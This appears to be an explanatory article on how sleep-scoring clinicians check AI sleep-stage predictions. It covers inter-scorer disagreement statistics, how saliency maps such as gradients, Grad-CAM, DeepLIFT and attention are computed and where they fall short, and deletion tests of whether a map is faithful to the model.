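# How clinicians use saliency explanations to check AI predictions on ambiguous cases

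## Sleep staging, saliency maps and ambiguous cases

A saliency explanation marks the parts of an image or recording that most influenced an AI model's output. In medicine the output is usually a label, and the marks show the clinician where to look first when checking it. Sleep medicine is a good test of how much this helps, because a single night involves hundreds of small labelling decisions, and trained people who follow the published rules still disagree on many of them.

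Polysomnography is an overnight recording of brain activity (EEG), eye movement (EOG), muscle tone (EMG), breathing and other signals. Software divides the recording into 30-second stretches called epochs. Recordings in *Multicenter evaluation of the Waveband system for automated sleep assessment* (2026) averaged 960 epochs. Sleep staging means labeling each epoch as Wake, N1, N2, N3 or REM. N1 to N3 run from light to deep sleep, and REM is the stage with rapid eye movements. The person who assigns the labels, a specially trained technician or clinician, is called the scorer. The rules come from the scoring manual of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM), which replaced a 1968 manual in 2007 and, according to *Sleep Stage Scoring*, merged two deep-sleep stages into N3. The sequence of labels, called the hypnogram, is used to calculate the figures a physician reads, such as total sleep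 time or the share of the night in REM.

### The checking task

Machine-learning models can now stage a night of sleep far faster than any person. Phan and Mikkelsen (2021), in *Automatic Sleep Staging of EEG Signals*, considered the problem basically solved for healthy sleepers, though models still performed worse on data from people with sleep disorders. Clinics still have a person check the results. Rusanen, Jouan and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model*, note that current clinical recommendations forbid relying on automatic staging alone and call for a thorough manual review.

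The scorer's job then changes from labelling to checking. A model proposes a stage for each epoch, and the scorer accepts it, changes it or defers it for another look. In a study by Rusanen and colleagues, ten scorers from seven sleep centres worked roughly this way on 50 home recordings. Each ran an automatic analysis first and then inspected and corrected the result, because that is common clinical practice. They could also flag a label as uncertain, and 3,936 epochs, a tenth of the data, received this flag from at least one scorer.

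The model's proposed stage can come with a saliency map, which highlights the stretches of signal that most influenced the output. In an epoch the model labelled N2, for example, the map might highlight half a second of EEG. The scorer can then judge whether that half-second is the kind of evidence the manual requires.

### What scorers look for

The *General Instructions* for the AASM's test for scorers list the signals shown on screen: three EEG channels, two EOG channels and chin EMG, followed by heart, snoring, leg and breathing signals. Staging depends mostly on the EEG, EOG and chin EMG.

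Scorers use alpha waves to tell Wake from N1. These waves have a frequency of roughly 8 to 13 cycles per second, are strongest at the back of the head, and appear when a relaxed person closes their eyes. Scorers mark an epoch as Wake if it has alpha rhythm for more than half its length, and as N1 if the alpha attenuates and a flatter EEG of mixed frequencies replaces it for more than half the epoch. The two landmarks of N2 are the sleep spindle, a burst of faster waves lasting at least half a second, and the K-complex, a single large wave that stands out sharply from its background.

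Under the manual's criterion, an epoch is N3 if slow-wave activity takes up at least 20% of it, or six of its thirty seconds. Scorers usually call these slow waves delta waves, and only those larger than 75 microvolts from peak to trough count.

Identifying REM sleep requires a combination of features. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) wrote the rule in logical form: if rapid eye movements are present, chin muscle tone is low, and the EEG is low in amplitude and mixed in frequency, then classify as REM. Sawtooth waves, a run of notched triangular waves, support the classification. The researchers needed 36 such rules, drawing on 15 distinct signal features, to cover the manual.

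### Where ambiguity comes from

A case is ambiguous when competent experts applying the same rules may reasonably label it differently. Sleep recordings can be ambiguous in several ways, and each needs a different kind of checking.

Some signals are close to a scoring threshold. In *Reliability of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine rules*, Younes, Kuna and colleagues (2018) compared digital measurements of delta waves with experienced technologists' scoring. The technologists assigned N3 at delta times ranging from 3 to 17 seconds, although the rule requires at least 6. The border between Wake and N1 can also be hard to score, because about a tenth of people show no alpha rhythm when they close their eyes and the scorer has to rely on subtler signs.

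Other epochs contain a transition. Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues (2023), in *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*, describe an epoch that starts as N2 and ends as N3, where scorers may all see the change at the same moment and still choose different labels. Schaekermann, Law and colleagues (2018), in *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, suggest a physiological reason. Groups of neurons may take minutes to pass from one state to another, and distant parts of the brain may be in different states at once, so scorers following the manual must give one label to something that has no single stage. This is a hypothesis, and transitions do not explain all disagreement. Across the 50 recordings of Nikkonen and colleagues, those with more shifts between N1 and N2 also had more confusion between the two stages, but the same link was weak for Wake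 and N1 and for N2 and N3. *Interrater agreement between American and Chinese sleep centers* (2019) notes that in earlier work only the change from N2 to REM showed the low agreement expected at transitions.

Artifacts from movement, sweat and loose electrodes can also make a recording ambiguous. Rusanen and colleagues warn that these artifacts can mimic the patterns of a particular sleep stage. For example, slow drift from a sweaty electrode can look like delta waves.

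Some epochs cannot be settled in isolation. Under the manual, N2 continues through epochs that contain no spindle or K-complex until something ends it, so the right label for one epoch can depend on what happened a minute earlier. Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) had three technologists discuss 30 disputed epochs. In three of these, the disagreement disappeared once the technologists had resolved an earlier epoch nearby. In three, including one from the first group, the label depended on how many times the scorer had reviewed the night's recording, because patterns peculiar to a patient sometimes become recognisable only towards the end.

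Experts also interpret the same rule differently. Some scorers measure the length of every delta wave, while others judge the overall look of the epoch. Nikkonen and colleagues suggest this as a likely cause of disagreement over N3. On the same 50 recordings, one scorer found 2,658.5 minutes of N3 and another found 6,373. Pairs of scorers from the same centre agreed more closely than any other pairs, which suggests that local habits influence scoring.

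Amplitude scaling, the display setting that makes waves look taller or flatter, was one of the two most frequent sources of disagreement in the 2018 discussions, along with epochs that contained several stages. Disagreement caused by scaling hardly reflects ambiguity in the signal, since two people may agree once they use the same scale.

### How often experts disagree

The most often cited figure for agreement among sleep scorers is 82.6%, from Rosenberg and Van Hout (2013), *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine Inter-scorer Reliability Program*, who wanted to find weak spots in the scoring manual. More than 2,500 scorers, most with at least three years of experience, made over 3.2 million decisions on 1,800 epochs, and 82.6% of those decisions matched the label that the majority chose. Later papers sometimes present this figure as the agreement between two experts, but agreement with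 a majority is higher than agreement between two scorers. In a study by Nikkonen and colleagues, scorers matched the majority on 86.3% of epochs but matched one another on only 79.1%.

Percentages of this kind also flatter scorers whenever one label is common, because two people who guess will often coincide. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

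$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of epochs on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two scorers sort 100 epochs into N1 and not-N1. Each labels ten epochs N1, and five of those are the same epochs. They agree on 5 epochs of N1 and 85 of not-N1, so $p_o = 0.90$, while $p_e = 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$. Kappa is therefore $0.08 / 0.18$, or about 0.44. It is only moderate despite 90% agreement because most of that agreement is on epochs that neither scorer labelled N1.

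By a common convention, kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement and anything higher as almost perfect, though the cut-offs are arbitrary. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters. Nikkonen and colleagues obtained 0.71 with ten scorers from seven centres in Europe and Australia. *Polysomnography in Transition*, a 2025 review, gives 0.76 from a meta-analysis. In *Evaluation of a Contactless Sleep Monitoring Device for Sleep Stage Detection* (2026), two reviewers of home recordings from healthy people reached a mean of 0.71 before they settled on a consensus.

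*Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* (Choi, Ha and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher agreement, 0.93, among three scorers on 30 patients from one hospital. All three had at least ten years of experience and had trained together on the manual to align their readings of it. Their agreement still fell to 0.86 on patients with severe sleep apnea, whose breathing repeatedly stops, interrupting their sleep.

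| Stage | Rosenberg and Van Hout: agreement with majority | Nikkonen and colleagues: kappa | Meta-analysis in *Polysomnography in Transition*: kappa | Choi and colleagues: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 84% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| N1 | 63% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| N2 | 85% | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| N3 | 67% | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| REM | 90% | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| All stages | 82.6% | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

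The columns are not strictly comparable because the studies differ in their patients, their scorers and how they calculated agreement. The meta-analysis drew its overall figure and its stage figures from different sets of studies, so the overall figure can be higher than every stage figure. The ranking of stages is more consistent across columns. N1 has the lowest or joint lowest agreement in every column, and agreement on REM is good. In Nikkonen and colleagues' data, all ten scorers chose N1 on only 141 epochs, 4.3% of those that the majority scored as N1.

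The high agreement figures from a single hospital suggest that joint training can remove much of the disagreement that comes from interpreting the scoring rules differently. They do not show that the trained group is right, because three people who have agreed on how to treat a borderline epoch will give it the same label even if the signal supports another one equally well.

The share of epochs that counts as ambiguous also depends on how many people score them. In three separate datasets, Bakker, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*, found complete agreement on 46% of epochs with six scorers, 38% with nine and 32% with twelve. The curve they fitted, $y = 98x^{-0.44}$ for $x$ scorers, gives less than 25% at 24 scorers. They conclude that the vast majority of epochs can be considered ambiguous, which seems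 too strong because one careless score is enough to break unanimity.

### What discussion resolves

If experts disagree because one of them overlooked a spindle, discussion should resolve the disagreement. Schaekermann and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 36 experts in twelve panels of three. Each panel staged one full night of sleep, first independently and then in three rounds of review, and the twelve nights totaled 10,349 epochs. In each round, one expert reviewed the disputed epochs alone and saw the others' labels and reasons under pseudonyms. The expert then chose a label again and cited at least one rule from the manual to support it.

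The panels disagreed at first on 4,543 epochs, or 44%. Review settled 2,876 of them and left 1,667, more than a third, unresolved.

A logistic regression, which estimates how much each variable raises or lowers the odds of an outcome, linked the initial disagreement to several factors. The odds of disagreement roughly doubled in panels that mixed more and less experienced scorers, and also roughly doubled for patients with Parkinson's disease compared with healthy sleepers. Different frequency filters on the experts' screens raised the odds by about two thirds. Differences in amplitude scaling and geographic location had smaller effects, and differences in professional credentials had no significant effect. With only twelve panels, each with its own patient, one eccentric scorer or one unusual night could noticeably shift the panel-level results.

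Whether the panel resolved a dispute depended mostly on which feature it concerned. Disagreement over slow waves had by far the largest effect: epochs tended to stay unresolved when some panel members cited slow waves in their reasons and others did not. Disagreements over low-amplitude mixed-frequency EEG, arousals, alpha rhythm, K-complexes and spindles had the next largest effects. Disputes that involved slow eye movements or major body movements usually ended in consensus. Disputes lasted longer when the dominant EEG frequency changed within the epoch, which fits the account of transitions above. Differences in amplitude scaling led to disagreement but did not make it last longer.

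The feature effects are partly circular. Each rule assigns a stage, so an expert who still votes for N3 in the last round will cite slow waves, and a colleague who votes for N2 will not. Their disagreement about slow waves is therefore partly the same as their disagreement about the stage. The ranking of features is still informative, and it matches the trouble scorers have with the six-second threshold.

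These disputes can affect patient care, because physicians use the share of sleep labelled REM when they assess sleep apnea and some neurological diseases. After review, the share that panels labelled REM fell significantly, with changes between −7.5% and +1.4%.

Face-to-face discussion led to more complete agreement. The three technologists in the 2018 study agreed unanimously on all 30 epochs they discussed, although they could have declared any of them irresolvable. It is hard to know how far to trust this result, because when Schaekermann and colleagues ran in-person sessions while designing their online system, they saw discussions shift towards the views of the most dominant experts. They hid participants' identities for that reason.

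### Reference labels, errors and over-reliance

Researchers judge a model's predictions against a reference label, which they count as correct. This label may come from one expert or from a consensus of several. Under the AASM's accreditation standards, described in its *Inter-scorer Reliability (ISR) Fact Sheet*, scorers compare their work epoch by epoch with that of one designated physician. Researchers more often take a majority vote, which can produce different labels from a discussion. On the 30 epochs from 2018, the majority's labels and those that the same three people reached by discussion agreed with a kappa of only 0.54. Nikkonen and colleagues' majority vote tied on 3.6% of epochs, and they broke the ties with an order of stages that they describe as arbitrary.

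Researchers then summarise how well a model matches the reference labels. Accuracy, the share of epochs that match, can be high even when the model does badly on a rare stage. The F1 score for a stage is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For N1, precision is the share of epochs the model labelled N1 that are also N1 in the reference, and recall is the share of reference N1 epochs that the model labelled N1. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the stages with equal weight. Rusanen and colleagues' model, which used one EEG channel, had an accuracy of 81%. On N1 its precision was 0.50 and its recall 0.35, for an F1 of 0.41. The other four stages scored between 0.79 and 0.90, and N1 lowered the macro-F1 to 0.75 even though it made up less than a tenth of the epochs.

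Some of those mismatches are plain errors. An epoch full of spindles and K-complexes is N2, and any competent scorer should catch a model that calls it REM. In an ambiguous case, the mismatch may mean only that the model chose one defensible stage and the reference label was the other. Younes, Raneri and Hanly (2016), in *Staging sleep in polysomnograms*, made a similar distinction for human scorers. Outright errors affected fewer than 2% of epochs and personal bias about 3.5%, while 28% were equivocal, meaning that repeated scoring gave inconsistent labels. In individual patients, up to 76% of epochs were equivocal.

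*Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson's disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder* (2026) shows how disagreement between scorers affects the evaluation of a model. A second scorer rescored 31 recordings without seeing the model's or the first scorer's labels. Of these recordings, 21 were chosen because the model and the first scorer had agreed poorly. The model's mean kappa was 0.59 with the first scorer and 0.58 with the second, while the two scorers' mean kappa with each other was 0.54. An evaluation that treated the first scorer's labels as the truth would have counted many errors against the model that the second scorer would have made too.

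Over-reliance, accepting an AI output that the user should have rejected, raises the same difficulty. Researchers can count it reliably when the epoch is clear and the model mislabels it. For an ambiguous epoch, the count depends on whose label became the reference. A scorer who accepts the model's N1 label when four out of ten colleagues would have chosen the same label may have relied on the model too much, or may have agreed with it. Some AI assistants present arguments for the competing labels instead of recommending one.

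## How a saliency map is computed and what it leaves out

A sleep-staging model turns each epoch into one score per stage, and a saliency map traces one of those scores back to the signal. At 100 samples per second, a 30-second EEG epoch is a list of 3,000 voltages, $x_1$ to $x_{3000}$. The layers of the network combine them into five scores, $y^c$, where $c$ stands for Wake, N1, N2, N3 or REM. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

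$$p_c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_k e^{y^k}}$$

The model's prediction is normally the stage with the highest probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the five scores, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Different methods of tracing a score back to the input can give different maps for the same epoch. In *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram*, Sandhu, Koenig and colleagues (2026) applied five of these methods to one type of network, using recordings from 20 healthy adults and 100 patients, most of whom had sleep apnea. Their settings illustrate the choices a researcher has to make before producing a map.

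### Input gradients

The simplest map measures how much a stage's score would change if one sample of the signal changed very slightly:

$$S_i^c = \left|\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A single backward pass through the network gives all 3,000 derivatives. Sandhu and colleagues took the absolute value of each, as in the formula, so their gradient map shows where the score is sensitive but not whether a change there would raise or lower it.

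Sensitivity is a poor measure of importance when the evidence is overwhelming. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a network whose output is $y = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - i_1 - i_2)$. The output rises with the sum of the two inputs until that sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. When both inputs equal 1, a small change in either has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Deleting one input has no effect either. The same could happen with an N2 epoch that contains two clear K-complexes. If one K-complex is enough for the network's prediction, the map may leave both blank, although a scorer would point to them first.

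Some researchers multiply each gradient by the input value so that the map also reflects the sign and strength of the input, but any input with a zero gradient still scores zero.

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Many staging models are convolutional networks, which slide short filters along the signal. Each filter $k$ produces a feature map $A^k$, a record of how strongly its pattern is present at each moment $t$. Class activation mapping (CAM) works for networks that average every feature map over time and then add up the averages, with a weight $w_k^c$ for each filter and stage. Reordering the sums splits the score into moments:

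$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_t A_t^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_t \Big(\sum_k w_k^c A_t^k\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of moments, and the expression in brackets is the map. Few networks have exactly this structure. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to other convolutional networks by using gradients to calculate the weights. For a signal with one time axis, their formulas become:

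$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_t \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_t^k}, \qquad L_t^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_t^k\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ estimates how much filter $k$ matters for stage $c$. The map $L_t^c$ adds up the weighted feature maps at each moment, and ReLU sets negative totals to zero.

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative totals because those parts of an image probably belong to another category. This makes the cat's map cleaner in a photograph of a cat and a dog. But when an epoch falls between Wake and N1, a scorer needs to see the moments that belong to the other category. The same paper's remedy is to reverse the sign of the gradients, which produces a map of the regions whose removal would make the model more confident in the chosen category.

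Grad-CAM maps are also coarse because the last convolutional layer has fewer time points than the signal. In Sandhu and colleagues' network, that layer had 718 time points, which they stretched to 3,000 to draw the map over the EEG.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, compares the epoch with a second input, called the baseline or reference. Suppose the score for a stage is $t$ on the epoch and $t^0$ on the baseline. DeepLIFT divides the difference among the inputs, so that their contributions $C$ add up to it:

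$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t = t - t^0$$

To do so, it works backwards through the network one layer at a time. The multiplier $m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = C_{\Delta x \Delta t} / \Delta x$ is the contribution per unit of difference from the baseline, and multipliers combine across layers much as derivatives do:

$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i \Delta h_j}\, m_{\Delta h_j \Delta t}$$

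where the $h_j$ are the units of the layer in between. At a unit that bends its input $x$ into an output $y$, the basic rule, called Rescale, sets the multiplier to $\Delta y / \Delta x$. In the tiny network above, with a baseline of zero, the output has risen from 0 to 1, and each input receives 0.5.

DeepLIFT's comparison also avoids sudden jumps in credit at thresholds. Suppose a unit outputs nothing until its input exceeds 10 and then outputs the excess. Multiplying the gradient by the input credits the input with nothing just below 10 and with slightly more than 10 just above it. DeepLIFT credits the input with only the excess, which grows smoothly from zero. Many sleep epochs lie near a scoring threshold, and without this property two nearly identical epochs could receive very different maps.

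The Rescale rule fails when a network's output depends on two inputs together. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers, $\min(i_1, i_2)$. If the inputs are 3 and 2, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the 2, as do plain gradients. A second rule, RevealCancel, calculates positive and negative contributions separately and gives each input a credit of 1. This difference could matter for REM, which requires several features together. If a network encoded that requirement as a minimum, a map could mark faint eye movements and leave the muscle tone blank, even though the model depended on both.

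The same method name can refer to different calculations. Sandhu and colleagues describe the software they used for DeepLIFT as an approximation that multiplies the input's difference from the baseline by the average of two gradients, one at the epoch and one at the baseline. Contributions calculated this way may not add up to the change in output. For example, if an output equals its input up to 1 and then stays flat, the gradients are 0 at an input of 4 and 1 at a baseline of 0. The formula gives $4 \times 0.5 = 2$, but the output has changed by only 1.

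### Attention weights

Transformers, a family of networks built around a mechanism called attention, provide numbers that researchers can display without any backward pass. Phan, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021), in *SleepTransformer*, built a staging model that uses transformers alone. It first converts one EEG channel into 29 overlapping frames, each covering two seconds and each described by the strength of 128 frequencies. Every frame then gathers information from all the others. The weights for this exchange are:

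$$\mathbf{A} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{K}^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The matrices $\mathbf{Q}$ (queries) and $\mathbf{K}$ (keys) are two learned transformations of the frames, and $d$ is the length of the vector that describes a frame. The entry $a_{i,j}$ is how much frame $j$ contributes to the new description of frame $i$, so the sum of column $j$ is how much frame $j$ contributes to all the others. Phan and colleagues add these sums over eight parallel sets of weights, called heads, rescale the totals to between 0 and 1, and use them to colour the EEG.

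In their examples, the colour concentrates on K-complexes in N2 epochs and spreads out in N3 epochs, where delta waves occur throughout. They warn that summing over heads may hide patterns visible in individual heads. The two-second frames also limit the detail, since a sleep spindle may last only half a second.

Attention, unlike the other methods, has no target stage. The weights are the same whether the scorer is considering N1 or Wake, and they are never negative, so a strongly coloured frame may have supported the proposed stage, counted against it, or carried information that later layers ignored.

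Phan and colleagues trained and tested the model on two public databases, both labelled by scorers under the 1968 manual. From the Sleep Heart Health Study, with 5,791 people aged 39 to 90, they excluded recordings that did not include all five sleep stages and kept 30% of the participants for testing. Accuracy was 87.7%, with a kappa of 0.828, but the F1 score for N1 was only 0.46. SleepEDF-78 contains 78 healthy people aged 25 to 101, most of them recorded on two nights. On this database, the model's accuracy was 81.4% when trained from scratch and 84.9% when pretrained on the Sleep Heart Health Study.

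### Choices behind the picture

Every method except attention needs a target class, the stage whose score the map explains. Sandhu and colleagues chose the predicted stage. A map for another stage can differ considerably. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked a model about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" marked the body and the map for "yellow" marked the cap. A map can be drawn even for an unlikely target. In another experiment, they altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the model assigned "airliner" a probability close to 1. The probability of the dog's breed fell to about $10^{-20}$, yet the map for that breed still marked the dog. A scorer therefore cannot judge how probable N1 is from a map for N1.

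DeepLIFT and some related methods also need a baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing it by deciding what to measure differences against. They used a blank background for handwritten digits and the usual frequencies of the four letters for DNA. Sleep recordings have no obvious equivalent. Sandhu and colleagues used zero, which they first justify as a flat signal without brain activity. But they also note that they had already subtracted each recording's average, so zero means the person's mean EEG level. The network assigns scores to this flat line too, and the map explains only the difference between those scores and the epoch's.

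Two of their other methods handle the baseline differently. Integrated gradients averages the gradients at 50 points on a straight line from the baseline to the epoch, then multiplies the average by the difference between the epoch and the baseline. SHAP GradientExplainer uses 20 other epochs from the same sleeper as the baseline instead of a flat signal, so its map shows what is unusual about this epoch for this person.

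Researchers may smooth the raw values because a contribution for every hundredth of a second makes a ragged picture. If only a half-second spindle influenced the score, with a uniform value of 1, averaging over a two-second window lowers the peak to 0.25 and spreads the mark over two and a half seconds. Smoothing can also erase a wave whose peaks contribute positively and troughs negatively, because the values cancel out.

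A display threshold then hides the weak values. To draw boxes around objects, Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of a map's maximum. That threshold suited photographs, but there is no particular reason to use it for EEG. If the strongest stretch contributes 2.0 and another contributes 0.5, the weaker one is at 25% of the maximum, so it appears with a 15% threshold but not with a 30% threshold.

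### Why a map for the predicted stage can hide ambiguity

This illustrative example uses only two stages, N1 and Wake. The opening and closing stretches of epochs A and B contribute to the scores, and both scores are zero on the baseline.

| | Epoch A | Epoch B |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to N1 (opening, closing) | (2.0, 0.5) | (2.0, 0.5) |
| Contributions to Wake (opening, closing) | (0.4, 2.0) | (0.1, 0.1) |
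| Total scores for N1 and Wake | 2.5 and 2.4 | 2.5 and 0.2 |
| Probability of N1 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| N1 minus Wake (opening, closing) | (1.6, −1.5) | (1.9, 0.4) |

The model predicts N1 for both epochs, and the N1 maps are identical. In each, a scorer would see a strong mark on the opening stretch and a faint one on the closing stretch. But in epoch A, the closing stretch is also strong evidence for Wake, and the model scores Wake almost as high as N1.

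The last row is a contrastive map, which subtracts the contributions to one stage from the contributions to another. Its values add up to the difference between the two stages' scores, which is 0.1 for epoch A and 2.3 for epoch B. Only this map shows that the end of epoch A is disputed. Shrikumar and colleagues used the same subtraction to find which pixels to erase to turn an image of an 8 into a 3 or a 6.

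Explaining the probability instead of the score would seem to solve the problem, since the probability already depends on both stages. With two stages, its gradient is:

$$\frac{\partial p_{N1}}{\partial x_i} = p_{N1}(1 - p_{N1})\left(\frac{\partial y^{N1}}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial y^{W}}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The part in brackets compares the evidence for N1 with the evidence for Wake. The factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.25 for epoch A and 0.08 for epoch B, so for equal differences in the brackets, the gradients are about three times as large in epoch A, the uncertain one. But the factor is the same for every sample in an epoch, so it cancels when the software divides each map by its own maximum, as displays commonly do, and the scorer can't see it. If the software also takes absolute values, the map loses the sign that separates evidence for N1 from evidence for Wake.

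Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain the score rather than the probability for another reason. A probability cannot exceed 1, so when several strong inputs push it to its limit, each receives a smaller share than it would alone. To account for the other classes, they suggest subtracting an input's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to the class being explained. With two stages this gives half the contrastive map, but with five it can hide evidence for a competing stage. The closing stretch of epoch A contributes 0.5 to N1 and 2.0 to Wake. If it contributes nothing to N2, N3 and REM, its average contribution is $(0.5 + 2.0)/5 = 0.5$. Subtracting this from its contribution to N1 leaves zero, so the stretch looks neutral even though it strongly favors Wake.

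It is therefore better to compare the proposed stage with one named rival. The software must choose the rival, usually the stage with the second-highest score, and an epoch that could be Wake, N1 or REM needs more than one comparison. Subtracting one stage's map from the other's also gives zero for a stretch that contributes 2.0 to both, so it looks the same as a stretch that contributes nothing to either. Showing the two separate maps beside the contrastive one would make the difference visible.

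Two saliency maps may be hard to tell apart. Selvaraju and colleagues found that fine-grained gradient maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph looked nearly identical. They also showed people maps of images containing two kinds of object and asked which object each map depicted. People chose correctly 44% of the time with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, and 61% of the time when the researchers combined it with Grad-CAM.

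### The influence of neighbouring epochs

A contrastive map still covers only one 30-second epoch, while most current models stage an epoch partly from the epochs around it. In the usual design, as Phan and Mikkelsen describe it, one part of the network summarises each epoch separately, and another part revises each summary using the epochs before and after it. Many systems label a whole sequence at once and then move forward by one epoch, so the same epoch receives several predictions, each made with a different set of neighbours. Combining these predictions improves accuracy, but no single set of neighbours then explains the final label.

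Some models add a conditional random field (CRF), a component that scores whole sequences of stages. Aggarwal, Khadanga and colleagues (2018), in *A Structured Learning Approach with Neural Conditional Random Fields for Sleep Staging*, used one to stage sleep from airflow, arguing that some transitions, such as a direct step between REM and deep sleep, are extremely unlikely. In its common form, a CRF chooses the sequence of labels with the highest total:

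$$\text{total} = \sum_t y_t^{c_t} + \sum_t T_{c_{t-1},\,c_t}$$

where $c_t$ is the label of epoch $t$, $y_t^{c_t}$ is that epoch's score for the label, and $T$ is a learned score for each transition. As an illustration, suppose an epoch between two N2 epochs scores 1.3 for N1 and 1.0 for N2. If each step from N2 to N2 adds 1.0, and steps into or out of N1 add nothing, then N2 wins by 3.0 to 1.3. The signal in the epoch favoured N1, and a map of that epoch cannot show why the model chose N2. A scorer might well approve of the label, since the manual's rule for continuing N2 can lead to the same result.

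Sandhu and colleagues' network includes a conditional random field (CRF), but they computed every saliency map on the scores that go into it. They reason that the CRF learns nothing from the EEG itself. Leaving the CRF out of the maps may still matter most where scorers need help. On the healthy sleepers, the network had an F1 score for N1 of 0.63 with a CRF and 0.48 without one, while no other stage gained more than about 0.02. Among the patients, N1 gained less, between 0.03 and 0.06.

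SleepTransformer uses a second set of transformers to exchange information between epochs. The attention weights in this second set show directly how much each neighbouring epoch contributed to the description of a given epoch. Phan and colleagues draw these weights as a bar chart beside the coloured EEG. The version they tested for accuracy reads 21 epochs at a time, or ten and a half minutes, but the version they used for the pictures reads 11.

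In one of their examples, the weights for N2 epochs fall mainly on neighbours with clear N2 features, while the weights for N1 epochs are spread out. They attribute this spread to the features that N1 shares with both Wake and N2. In another example, the model classifies epochs close to a change of stage by relying heavily on epochs further from the boundary, where the features are more reliable. The chart has the same limits as the attention map within an epoch. A tall bar shows that a neighbour was influential, but not which of its waves mattered or which stage they favoured.

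A map still leaves much to interpret, as one epoch in Phan and colleagues' pictures shows. The model labelled it N3, but the reference label was N1. They conclude that the epoch is more likely a transition from N3 to N2, because the signal contains delta activity and a large K-complex, and because N3, N1, N2 is an odd sequence in the reference labels. If they are right, the reference label was wrong, and the model's N3 was at best one of two defensible answers. They reached this view by reading the EEG and the order of the stages, much as a scorer would without a map.

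## Testing whether the map shows what the model used

A scorer who sees a marked stretch of EEG can judge whether it is good evidence for the proposed stage. In doing so, the scorer judges the saliency map's plausibility, which is how well it matches what an expert would regard as good evidence. Nobody can tell from the EEG signal how faithful the map is, meaning how well it reflects what the model used.

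Suppose an N2 epoch contains a sleep spindle at second 8 and a burst of noise from a loose electrode at second 21. The model labels the epoch N2, but only because loose electrodes happened to be common during N2 in its training recordings. A map that marks the spindle is plausible but unfaithful, and it is more likely to mislead than a faithful but implausible map that marks the noise, because it encourages the scorer to trust the model on the basis of a spindle the model did not use. The model may also label a REM epoch N2 if it contains the same noise.

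A scorer who checks a map against the manual can test only whether the map is plausible, because the signal, the map and the rules contain no information about the inside of the model. The check is still useful, since a spindle is evidence for N2 however the scorer came to notice it, but that evidence supports the label and not the model. An implausible map is harder to interpret, because either the model used poor evidence or it used good evidence and the map is wrong. Finding out which requires experiments on the model.

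### Deleting the marked signal

The most direct experiment is to remove the stretches that the map ranks highest and measure how far the model's output falls. Ma and Wang (2026), in *EEG-Xplain*, summarise the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[F^{(0)} - F^{(k)}\right]$$

Here $F^{(0)}$ is the average output for the class in question on intact signals, and $F^{(k)}$ is the average after the $k$ highest-ranked pieces are deleted. A high value means that the output fell early and by a large amount. This value means little alone because almost any damage to a signal lowers the output. Ma and Wang therefore also delete pieces in random order and subtract the resulting value.

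Guo and Sun (2024), in *SomnoNet*, ran a test of this kind on sleep staging. Their network cuts each epoch into short segments and represents each segment as a list of features. They replaced the features of the highest-ranked segments with a fixed baseline, starting with 10% of segments and increasing to 50%, and measured how much the model's confidence in its original label fell. For comparison, they did the same with random segments and with the lowest-ranked ones.

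| Segments deleted | AOPC | Fall in confidence at 20% deletion | Labels changed at 20% deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 0.105 | 0.060 | 6.0% |
| Random | 0.050 | 0.027 | 2.3% |
| Lowest-ranked | 0.039 | 0.018 | 1.3% |

The map carries information about the model, since deleting the segments it ranks highest has about twice the effect of deleting random ones. But the effects are small. Deleting the top-ranked fifth of segments left the model's label unchanged on 94% of epochs. The model also uses neighbouring epochs as input, and these may have been enough to preserve the label. If so, a map of one epoch leaves out much of what the model used. Guo and Sun ran the test only on epochs that the model had classified correctly.

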